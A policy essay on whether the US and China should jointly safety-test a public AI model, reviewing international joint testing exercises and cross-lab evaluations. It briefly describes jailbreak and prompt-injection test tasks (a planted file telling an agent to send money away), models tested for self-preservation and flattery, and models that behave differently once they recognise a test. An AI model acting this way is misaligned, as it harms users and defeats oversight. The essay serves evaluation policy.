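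His examples are striking, but they come from a handful of conversations with models that now have successors, and they include no success rate or agreed standard for a dangerous answer. A joint test could supply both. Colville's standard would also be a good way to judge the joint test itself. The teams could record the failures they found and repeat the same tests on the developer's next release.

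AI companies have a mixed record on written safety promises. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek was missing when the organizers renewed them the following summer, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The article also reports that Chinese firms joined developers around the world in making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but none of the Chinese firms had fulfilled theirs by the time it was published. It describes compliance elsewhere as patchy too. More recently, the research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites this finding while arguing for talks.

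A joint announcement could also gloss over the two countries' different ideas of safety. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released "AI safety" standards that call for red-teaming and filtering training data. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) connects these practices to the party's system of information control. If the two teams reported only that they had red-teamed a model for safety, an American reader might think of bioweapons while a Chinese official thought of political speech. Publishing the test questions would remove most of the ambiguity.

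### Agencies that cannot follow through

Even sincere leaders may lack the staff and authority to turn a test into anything more. The Asia Society describes an expertise-authority gap in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models have little power and the powerful agencies lack their expertise. It warns that when leaders endorse cooperation under these conditions, they get "a channel rather than a process".

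CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it can only make recommendations, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started because he had worked at Anthropic. In June administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports while the government implemented a new executive order. Under such an instruction, CAISI could run a joint test but might not be able to publish the result.

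The Chinese side has a similar problem. In a 2024 document, the Communist Party called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a body that would test advanced models. China instead created CnAISDA, which AI Frontiers described in 2025 as having no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad but cannot direct the industry ministry, the internet regulator or the security services. One of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American trade with it and technology transfers to it. The list doesn't forbid all contact, but American testers would want legal advice before sharing files with the academy.

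The Asia Society doesn't conclude that the two governments should stop. It expects a process lasting at least one or two years, which might include technical channels for evaluation and small confidence-building measures. It also hopes the talks will push both governments to give their testers more authority. A joint test might help bring that about if officials discovered halfway through that nobody had the power to approve a plan or release a result. But it might also let them avoid the problem, since two laboratories could compare scores on a public model for years without needing a decision from senior officials.

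### Chinese distrust of American motives

Chinese sceptics also make the theater charge. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected the September talks to yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and thought Washington wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost" before the November midterms, according to Asia Times. Chen predicted that American efforts to contain China would become more obvious after the vote. The evidence since then is mixed. Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen after the elections, and the two reached their understanding on military AI, so electoral advantage cannot fully explain Washington's interest in talks. But Udinmwen reported that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at about the same time.

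Some Chinese observers suspect that the United States is using safety to hold China back. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in Track II meetings, reports that they see a pattern in American behavior: Washington relies on pressure when its technological lead is large and asks for negotiations and guardrails when the lead shrinks. The timing fits this pattern, since American interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, when several estimates put Chinese models only six to twelve months behind. It would also fit an honest fear that Chinese models could soon match Mythos at hacking. Geopolitechs adds a commercial motive, because safety reviews that delayed American releases would help Chinese companies catch up unless China adopted similar reviews. An American official could hold all of these motives at once. The Chinese suspicion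 has some evidence behind it, since Chris McGuire has called for agreements that would constrain China.

Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), the account linked to China's state broadcaster, set a condition for talks at the end of August: the United States should first prove its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account called American proposals for "control" an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". Chinese officials also wondered why Anthropic, which says it fears misuse, denied China access to Mythos for ordinary purposes. Washington would struggle to meet the demand for equal rules because much of its own testing is voluntary.

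Some Chinese experts worry that American testers could use joint evaluations to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies and on sensitive industrial or government data. They have some reason to worry. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials recommended the dialogue partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese analysts also fear that Congress or a later president could drop an arrangement and then use what China had disclosed as evidence that it was "non-compliant". Others worry that a two-country framework would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries.

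### Which objections apply to public models

Many of these arguments would also apply to an incident hotline or a seminar. Leaders can take credit for any meeting, weak agencies will struggle to carry out any agreement, and a new president can abandon what the last one started. Anyone who finds these points decisive has reason to expect little from any AI talks.

Some critics worry about real commitments rather than empty ones. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes conversation but warns against formal commitments that "look like deliverables from a summit", since an honest party would keep them and a dishonest one could cheat undetected. A joint test that bound neither country would avoid this criticism, but others would call it empty for the same reason.

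The fears of theft and spying are much weaker when the model is public. Blumenthal's concern about intellectual property and the Chinese concern about intelligence collection both assume that one side gains access to the other's companies or files. Chinese experts regard deep "white-box" inspection, in which outsiders examine a model's inner workings, as a likely red line, but anyone can already inspect an open model's weights on their own computers. The logs could still reveal testing methods.

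Other objections become stronger. The R Street Institute argues that an AI research program that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it, and a downloaded model would not help an inspector tell them apart. Testing open models would also put more scrutiny on China, because open models are a Chinese strength, while the leading American companies sell closed models that would not be tested. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", a remark that Roytburg read as aimed at US chip controls or at rules that would favor a few leading models over open source. If a program tested Qwen every year and published its failures, Beijing could see it as helping OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models. Including gpt-oss would answer part of this complaint, but not the demand that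 America's most powerful models face the same scrutiny.

A joint test of a public model could also end without anyone acting on it. The developer decides whether to fix the model. CAISI cannot order OpenAI to fix gpt-oss, and CnAISDA has no evident power over Alibaba. Chinese companies have also become wary of American visitors, and in July 2026 several refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). If the same jailbreak works on the next Qwen, reconciling the two teams' scores will have achieved nothing unless someone with authority over the company has read the report.

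## The case for exchanging methods without joint tests or joint commitments

Supporters and critics of joint testing both judge it largely by whether it would lead to a serious agreement. Some American specialists want the two countries to compare how they test AI models even if no agreement follows. They don't ask for joint tests or commitments, and they expect each side to use what it learns for its own purposes. Others worry about where such talks could lead, or think they aim too low.

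### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He doubts that the two governments could currently reach binding agreements with real force. But each has national security reasons to make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, so each will make the most important decisions at home. Contact can still help each side improve its safety work and see what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's tests and safeguards will probably assume that it has none.

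In practice, officials would warn each other of emerging threats and compare ways of detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Americans have worked longer on the safety of advanced models, but China has four years' experience of detailed AI regulation, including mandatory registration and testing. Sheehan thinks Washington could learn from that system without copying its controls on speech. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he told a Brookings event in October that the two sides could also discuss how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognize a test, and how to build "sandboxes", computing environments that a model cannot break out of.

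Sheehan doesn't think exchanging methods requires trust. The Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk "very seriously", but over the course of a dialogue they can often tell whether those officials have thought hard about the problem. An official who has supervised a test for bioweapons knowledge should be able to explain what counted as a dangerous answer and who graded it, while someone who has only read a briefing will probably struggle. The Americans would gain confidence in Chinese officials' understanding of the risk, though not in their intentions.

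This kind of evidence is limited, because a country can send its best specialists to a meeting and ignore them at home. Sheehan accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee action, and would also analyze the other government's interests. His approach also weakens one of the main arguments for joint testing, which is that it serves as a rehearsal for verification. If each country acts for its own reasons, neither has made a promise for the other to check, so the rehearsal is worth much less.

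Safety in parallel works best for measures that a country would want even if its rival ignored them. A filter that blocks bioweapon recipes, for example, protects the country that installs it and hardly slows its developers. But a government that fears falling behind may agree to delay a powerful model by six months only if its rival does the same. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, and he would treat a binding agreement as a "bonus".

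### A regular exchange with no bargaining

In their Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander borrow Sheehan's word "parallel" and describe how such an approach would work. Technical experts from key agencies would meet regularly, and might also call each other when something urgent happened. They would start with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. A central topic would be how each side tests for these dangers before a model is released. Neither government would adopt a test in return for a concession, and the talks would exclude export controls.

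MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They point out that each government already favored the policy for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. A sceptic could call that theater, since neither side changed its plans. The statement was useful only if one government had doubted the other's position or if making the policy public made it more embarrassing to change later.

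MacCarthy and Schonander also call the security of open-source models an unsolved problem that "would benefit from a collaborative approach". But they warn Washington not to use the talks to pressure China to restrict such models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

On the day that commentary appeared, MacCarthy alone published a much more ambitious plan, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). It treats information sharing as a first confidence-building measure on the way to common certification. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control, and authorized auditors would test every model against them, including Chinese open models. In the United States, cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would have to confirm that a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. MacCarthy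 hopes this would head off bans that would also hurt American companies such as Airbnb, which reportedly uses Qwen in customer service. The joint commentary, by contrast, advises the two governments not to pursue even shared norms. The plans are compatible if certification proceeds separately, but a Chinese official who read both might wonder how long the exchange was meant to stay limited.

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, call for a shared understanding of the gravest risks and for good practice in reducing them. As a precedent, they cite China's response to the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of this kind, and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer write that many of China's rules now match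 European and North American ones, at least on paper. The episode suggests that China will sometimes adopt a foreign standard without a treaty. But gene-edited babies offered Beijing no obvious military advantage, so giving them up was easier than holding back an AI model would be.

Knight and Singer would have the two sides explain how they organize a test but not reveal its sensitive contents. In a "wet-lab" study, for instance, people with different levels of training work in a secure laboratory while researchers measure whether an AI model helps them make a dangerous substance. American and Chinese experts could discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes for the substance without revealing how they got the model to help. They could also compare content filters and other safeguards outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. Singer (2026), in *Trump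 and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, adds that Washington should consult leading developers to avoid accidentally giving away secrets, while remembering that these developers have their own interests. He also rejects any "chips for safety" deal.

Officials would often struggle to decide what was safe to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warned that safety technology is frequently dual use, and Sheehan admits that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. But nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, so officials would have to argue over individual cases.

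The exchange also depends on both sides having something to offer, and Knight and Singer say China must invest more in its technical capacity. Catherine Thorbecke's column in Jewish World Review cites some evidence of progress, a rise of roughly 60% in China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI between June 2025 and April 2026. Papers are an imperfect measure, since a country can publish many and still have few people who can run a difficult test.

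### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute accepts voluntary norms but not formal commitments. Its concern is almost the opposite of the theater charge. It fears that harmless talks will gradually turn into binding limits that only one side honors, and it cites two treaties as evidence.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. In R Street's account, the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, and its members planned their navies around it. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, leaving the others with fleets designed for limits that their rival no longer accepted. In the second case, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a vast secret weapons program, while the countries that complied didn't see the violation coming.

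R Street blames both failures on difficult verification and how little countries lost by defecting. That explanation fits the biological case better than the naval one, because Japan left the naval treaty openly and battleships are hard to hide. If R Street's history is right, the naval powers' mistake was relying on the treaty to last.

In both cases, honest countries built fewer battleships or gave up biological weapons, and a rival gained because they had kept to those limits. A joint test of a public model requires neither country to give up a capability. If China walked out halfway through, the United States would lose some staff time and the secrecy of any methods its testers had revealed, but it would not have fallen behind by keeping a promise.

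The treaties are more relevant to what a test might lead to. Suppose the two teams agree on a score above which a model counts as dangerous, and at the next summit their presidents announce that no company will release a model above it. American companies, watched by the press and Congress, might comply while a Chinese laboratory submitted one version for testing and kept a stronger one for the army. R Street warns against "verifiable metrics" at summits for a similar reason. Even without a limit, officials could read too much into good results on a public model.

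In the mid-2010s, the two governments also agreed to stop hacking each other. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis says that whatever force the deal had, if any, is mostly gone. Her colleague Kevin Allison expected AI talks to produce, at best, a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks.

### Those who want agreed limits

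Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wants the two countries to eventually reach agreements that constrain both, but he is more cautious about pursuing them now than MacCarthy and Schonander's account suggests. Just before the May summit, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he advised Trump not to seek an agreement in Beijing. He thinks that China would probably refuse meaningful limits, that nobody could verify them, and that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain technology.

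His plan is to combine a dialogue confined to safety with "maximum pressure", chiefly through tighter export controls on chips. He estimated that China was eight months behind the United States and thought that closing the loopholes in those controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that if China were far behind and feared American AI, it would have reason to accept limits on both sides and would be more likely to comply with them, because it would fear detection and reprisal.

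Nobody has tested this prediction about Beijing, and McGuire's own history supports it only partly. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months. On that account, a shared fright brought the two sides together, rather than one side's lead. McGuire considers waiting for an AI crisis too dangerous, but the technological gap he wants to widen has recently been shrinking. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that top Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May.

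Others also want an agreement but would pursue it differently. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argued in a May interview with The Wire China that the export controls have failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) calls for both countries to slow down and for using the threat of throttling to get a deal. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, expected no treaty from the September talks but wanted the governments to start discussing how to moderate the pace of development. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in November, suggested a narrower next topic, namely what developers must do before they release a system.

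### What each view implies for a joint test

In the works described here, none of these writers discusses joint US–Chinese testing of a public model, so their likely positions on it are inferences.

Knight and Singer would probably support a joint test. They want the two countries to coordinate testing for vulnerabilities, and they speak well of joint tests by Britain and the United States. Their proposed ban on discussing inner workings would matter less for an open model, but their advice to keep specific tactics private would still apply. The teams could exchange complete logs for published questions and only summaries for the rest, though this would make some disagreements impossible to resolve.

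MacCarthy has the most practical use for a joint test, because his certification plan would need tests that both countries accept. He and Schonander would probably welcome joint research on making open models harder to misuse, but oppose an exercise designed to produce evidence for restricting Chinese ones. Sheehan might be closer to indifferent, because he thinks it matters far more that both countries get better at safety than that they do the same things. Still, he would learn more about Chinese evaluators' understanding from a test than from a conversation, since they would have to produce results and defend them. He would presumably reject the test if Beijing asked for chips in return.

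R Street would have little reason to object to a single test with no pass mark. It would have even less reason if engineers ran the test, since R Street complains about the Treasury leading the talks. But it would object if officials proposed making the results a condition for release. Castro argues that this step is unnecessary because the two countries can do red-team testing together without shared laws or aligned regulations.

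McGuire would probably tolerate a test limited to safety, because he accepts that dialogue can build relationships and prepare for later negotiations. He would oppose it if American testers taught their Chinese counterparts how to get better performance from a model, or if Beijing used it to delay export controls. Goldstein and Salib might see little value in testing a public model, because doing so slows nobody down. But a deal to limit the pace of AI would probably require both governments to agree on how capable a model is, and their testers could practice reaching that agreement on a model they can both download.

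## What governments have learned by testing models together

Several governments have already tested models together, though not with a rival. The International Network of government testing bodies ran three joint exercises between late 2024 and the summer of 2025. Supporters of a US–China test can cite these exercises as evidence that joint work produces common methods. The participants published their disagreements along with their conclusions, so outsiders can see some of what they learned and how they learned it.

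### The pilot on Llama

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Their specialists met weekly and recorded the settings they chose. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they knew that current models had nearly mastered some of the tests, but they wanted to study how to test together rather than Llama itself.

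One test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between the American and Singaporean results was about 86 problems. The American and British teams put their margins of error at roughly half a percentage point, which rules out chance as the explanation.

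The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes for the difference in scores. The first was output parsing. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program then picks out the final number. A program written to match "1200", for example, may mark "$1,200.00" as wrong. The second was the token limit, which caps the length of an answer (a token is a word or part of a word). A model that reasons at length can hit the cap before reaching a conclusion. Once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Llama's measured error rate in Singapore's original test had been nearly three times the rate in the American test, entirely because of the software around the model.

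Parallel testing might well have missed this. Describing each method might not have helped either, since all three teams could truthfully say they had used eight examples and step-by-step reasoning.

They also tried SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, which the model has to recognize. The British score was 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, while the Singaporean team gave it basic instructions and four examples. The American team had it reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test.

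The scoring rule helps explain why instructions matter so much. SQuAD2.0 uses an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in a reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. If the reference answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model answers "Denver Broncos football team", its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 score is about 67%. Telling the model to give only the necessary words could raise its score without improving its understanding of the passage.

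One team had to correct a mistake on GSM8K. On SQuAD2.0, the teams had put different amounts of effort into drawing out the model's ability, which was not a mistake because the right amount depends on what the test is for, so they reported a range of results under different prompting strategies and discussed the trade-offs.

### When a limit lies between two scores

Such gaps would matter much more if a treaty attached consequences to a score. Suppose it required special safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous ability, and three laboratories got the results that the institutes got on SQuAD2.0. Only one of them would find that the model needed safeguards. A government that wanted to spare its own company could tell its testers to use basic prompts and then report their score honestly. A rival government could use better prompts, get a score above 80 and accuse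 the first of cheating, although neither had lied.

Correcting software errors would not remove the problem. Even after the debugging, the teams' scores would have fallen on opposite sides of a 95% limit on GSM8K, because the British score stayed at 94.8%. This may be because the British team apparently used different worked examples. With a margin of error of 0.6 points, that team couldn't have said with confidence whether the model was above or below the limit.

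Negotiators could write the prompts and settings into the treaty and order a retest when a score fell close to the limit. But prompts that suit today's models may get poor results from later ones, and a developer that knew the test in advance could train a model to do badly on it. Negotiators could instead accept the highest score that either team could reach and the other could repeat. This makes more sense for dangerous abilities, because a terrorist would also look for the best prompts. But the team with the higher score would have to show the other team how it got that score, and the Carnegie Endowment has advised American and Chinese experts to keep some of those techniques to themselves. A first exercise on harmless problems would avoid this conflict, so the teams would get no practice in resolving it.

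The institutes in the pilot discussed pre-registration, in which teams record their plan before anyone sees a result, and agreement on how to report negative findings. These measures would be more valuable between rivals than between allies, because neither side could quietly change its method after an unwelcome score or drop a test that had gone badly.

### Ten languages and a mistaken grader

The pilot also showed that Llama did better in English than in any other language tested, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The American team wrote its reasoning examples in English even when testing other languages, and the Network's members thought that native speakers could make such tests fairer. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes their second exercise, in February 2025, which examined whether models that seem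 safe in English are also safe in other languages.

Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages that included Mandarin and Cantonese. The participating institutes translated about 700 English prompts into more than 6,000 new ones. These covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and nonviolent crime, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, and people from the institutes checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, without saying which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili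 were unacceptable for at least one model. On privacy, however, English scored lower than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The main lesson about method came from the AI grader's disagreements with human graders, which occurred on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. In one prompt, the user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what kind of hair sample was needed. The AI grader called the answer acceptable, but the human grader didn't. If an American and a Chinese team both relied on this grader, their results could match and still be wrong, so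 agreement between teams isn't enough to show that a test works.

The institutes also found that they couldn't simply translate a test. Canada's graders pointed out that one prompt treated T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" as protected by copyright, although the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A request to copy the poem was a test of misuse in some countries and harmless in others. American and Chinese testers would run into much larger differences on political speech. They could leave such questions out, but would first have to identify them.

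The published results came from a single run in each language, and most languages had few graders. Vij and colleagues acknowledged both limits and called the findings indicative.

### Testing agents

The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, in January 2026.

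Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The teams assembled about 160 tasks from existing tests and new contributions, and translated them to compare results across nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so failures caused no real harm.

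One of the two agents used a closed model and the other an open-weight one. They behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. The closed model reached roughly 57% in its best language and the open one 35%, compared with top scores of about 99% in the earlier test of conversations, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and subjects had changed, but they suggest that a model that answers questions safely may still act unsafely.

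The teams also used two AI graders, which disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time. Errors that large could make a score meaningless. If humans pass 40% of an agent's attempts and an AI grader disagrees on a quarter of all attempts, the grader's figure could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, depending on whether it is too strict or too lenient. For most languages the AI graders were too lenient, so a government that relied on them would probably think an agent safer than it was.

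Britain led a separate set of tests on hacking. Teams from UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models the same tasks under the same basic settings, then changed settings to see which ones mattered. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. More randomness made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other, so identical settings can be unfair to one of the models. The models had also run into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, which the teams discovered only by going through the records. Some of those failures may have been due to the equipment.

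The participants applied what they had learned earlier in the agent exercise. They used two AI graders instead of one, recorded more about each answer than whether it passed, and translated the models' instructions as well as the questions. They also deliberately varied token limits, because an unsuitable limit had helped distort Singapore's first score. This is reasonable evidence that joint work can change how institutes test, though it comes from their own reports. It is less clear whether any developer changed a model as a result.

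The United States helped lead the pilot but is missing from the published lists of participants in both later exercises. The reason is unclear. Donald Trump took office between the pilot and the second exercise, and by the end of 2025 the Network had removed the word "safety" from its name, as China Focus noted. The United States later tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with Britain, so it did not give up joint testing altogether. Still, anyone planning a long program with China should consider that a change of administration could interrupt it, since American participation lapsed even with friendly countries.

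### What friends cannot show about rivals

None of the three exercises included a Chinese institution, although two varieties of Chinese were among the languages. Nor did any participant have much reason to fear the others. Singapore could give the Americans its code without worrying that they would use it against Singaporean companies, and its low score on GSM8K was at worst a little embarrassing. The pilot therefore shows that willing teams can trace a disagreement to its cause. It doesn't show whether a Chinese laboratory and CAISI would share the same material with each other, which is a political question.

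The participants also had no motive to deceive each other. No team held back effort to protect a company from its own country, or tried to catch another team doing so. They still did not disclose which company's model had done worse in the second exercise. Rival governments might insist on withholding this too, which would make their report less useful to anyone choosing a model.

A friendly exercise can also leave most of the control with one participant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, classifies Kenya's role in the language tests as "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. But Singapore built the tools and ran the models, and Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Dividing the work this way saved effort. Kenya also had a larger role in the agent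 exercise, for which it wrote ten new fraud tasks. But a Chinese institute would probably refuse Kenya's role in the language tests, with good reason, because a country that cannot run the whole test itself has to trust whoever did. Two rivals would each have to do nearly all the work, which would make their exercise slower and more expensive than the Network's.

### Two rival companies

In the summer of 2025, the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published their findings on the same day. OpenAI called this the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

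OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for problems that included flattering users, trying to preserve themselves and assisting misuse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. Anthropic's decision to publish the o3 result suggests that it was not trying only to embarrass its competitor.

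The two companies did not follow a common plan, so this was closer to parallel testing than to the Network's pilot. It was meant to reveal blind spots in each company's own testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, and using different methods suits that purpose well. In one respect the companies took a bigger step than a US–China test of Qwen would require, because both keep their weights secret and each let a competitor test its product. In other ways it was easier for them, because they work under the same legal system and neither has to suspect the other of building weapons.

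In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed following the companies' modest earlier exercise with a more serious one, under a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the plan. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API, the connection that ordinary software customers use, and promised not to keep the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #82* that the companies had "nearly agreed".

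OpenAI and Anthropic then dropped the plan, for reasons that remain unknown. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggested two. A tester could use a rival's answers to train a cheaper imitation of its model, and if a company released a model after a competitor's written warning, anyone who later sued the company could use that warning as evidence. These are an investment writer's guesses, but governments have similar worries. The US government already accuses Chinese firms of copying American models in this way. A government that signed a joint report that described a model as dangerous would find it harder to defend doing nothing, which might tempt officials to choose a test that was unlikely to find a problem.

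The companies have continued to cooperate. In September 2026 OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported the following month that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Talks on a firmer arrangement followed the 2025 tests within about a year, as supporters of small first steps would predict. But the arrangement failed, and it would have covered only models already on sale.

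### Two glossaries

The best evidence on shared vocabulary comes from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. According to Brookings (2025), participants found early on that the lack of common definitions limited their understanding of each other. But each side wrote its own glossary rather than trying to agree on a single wording. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the Chinese side's first set of definitions.

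The work was slow, and the first glossaries came out about five years after the dialogue began. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two sides proposed 20 more terms related to AI risk in Munich in February 2025 but exchanged definitions for only nine. The American experts added nine terms to their glossary in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

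Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) mostly covers weapons and military command, but it also defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if the event would do lasting harm to at least 20% of a country's people or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20% of the population is nearly 70 million people, so an AI-assisted attack that killed a million Americans might not count as a catastrophe. Testers who wanted to stop such an attack would need a much lower threshold.

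The American glossary doesn't define "evaluation," "benchmark" or "incident." It doesn't define "frontier model" either, although China Focus says it defines the term more precisely than either government does. The glossary's definitions are also unofficial. After years of work, the two sides have barely started to define the terms used in testing.

Testers may agree on definitions faster because they can't calculate a score without deciding what counts as a failure. In the agent exercise, the institutes agreed that an agent had failed if it carried out even part of a malicious task, and they set aside cases that a technical fault made impossible to judge. American and Chinese officials would need to make similar decisions to use a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials announced plans for such a channel shortly before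 the September summit. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether it is an incident when an agent obeys a hidden instruction and leaks a password. They might answer differently if it happened during a test, or if the agent tried but failed. Two teams that had sorted a few hundred such cases together could at least tell their governments where they disagreed.

### Which skills verification would use

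The published exercises have given testers practice in only some of the skills that verifying an agreement would require.

| What verification would require | Practice so far |
|---|---|
| Getting the same result from the same model | The institutes managed this on GSM8K by comparing code and logs |
| Agreeing how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities | The institutes exposed the problem in 2024 and measured the effect of some settings in 2025 |
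| Agreeing what counts as a failure | The institutes wrote common rules for languages and agents, but borderline cases remained |
| Agreeing on a limit that has consequences | None |
| Using the same terms for incidents | Very little |
| Testing a rival's model before its release | None |
| Detecting hidden training | None |
| Proving that the model shown is the model in use | None |

The first three skills would carry over to a serious agreement with little change, since inspectors would need reproducible tests whatever model they were examining. Agreed limits and incident terms might also carry over if a joint program included them. Two teams could choose a practice limit for a public model, test the model separately and compare verdicts. Because the verdicts would have no consequences, the teams would not learn how their governments behave under pressure, but they could find faults in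 the wording before a serious agreement relied on it.

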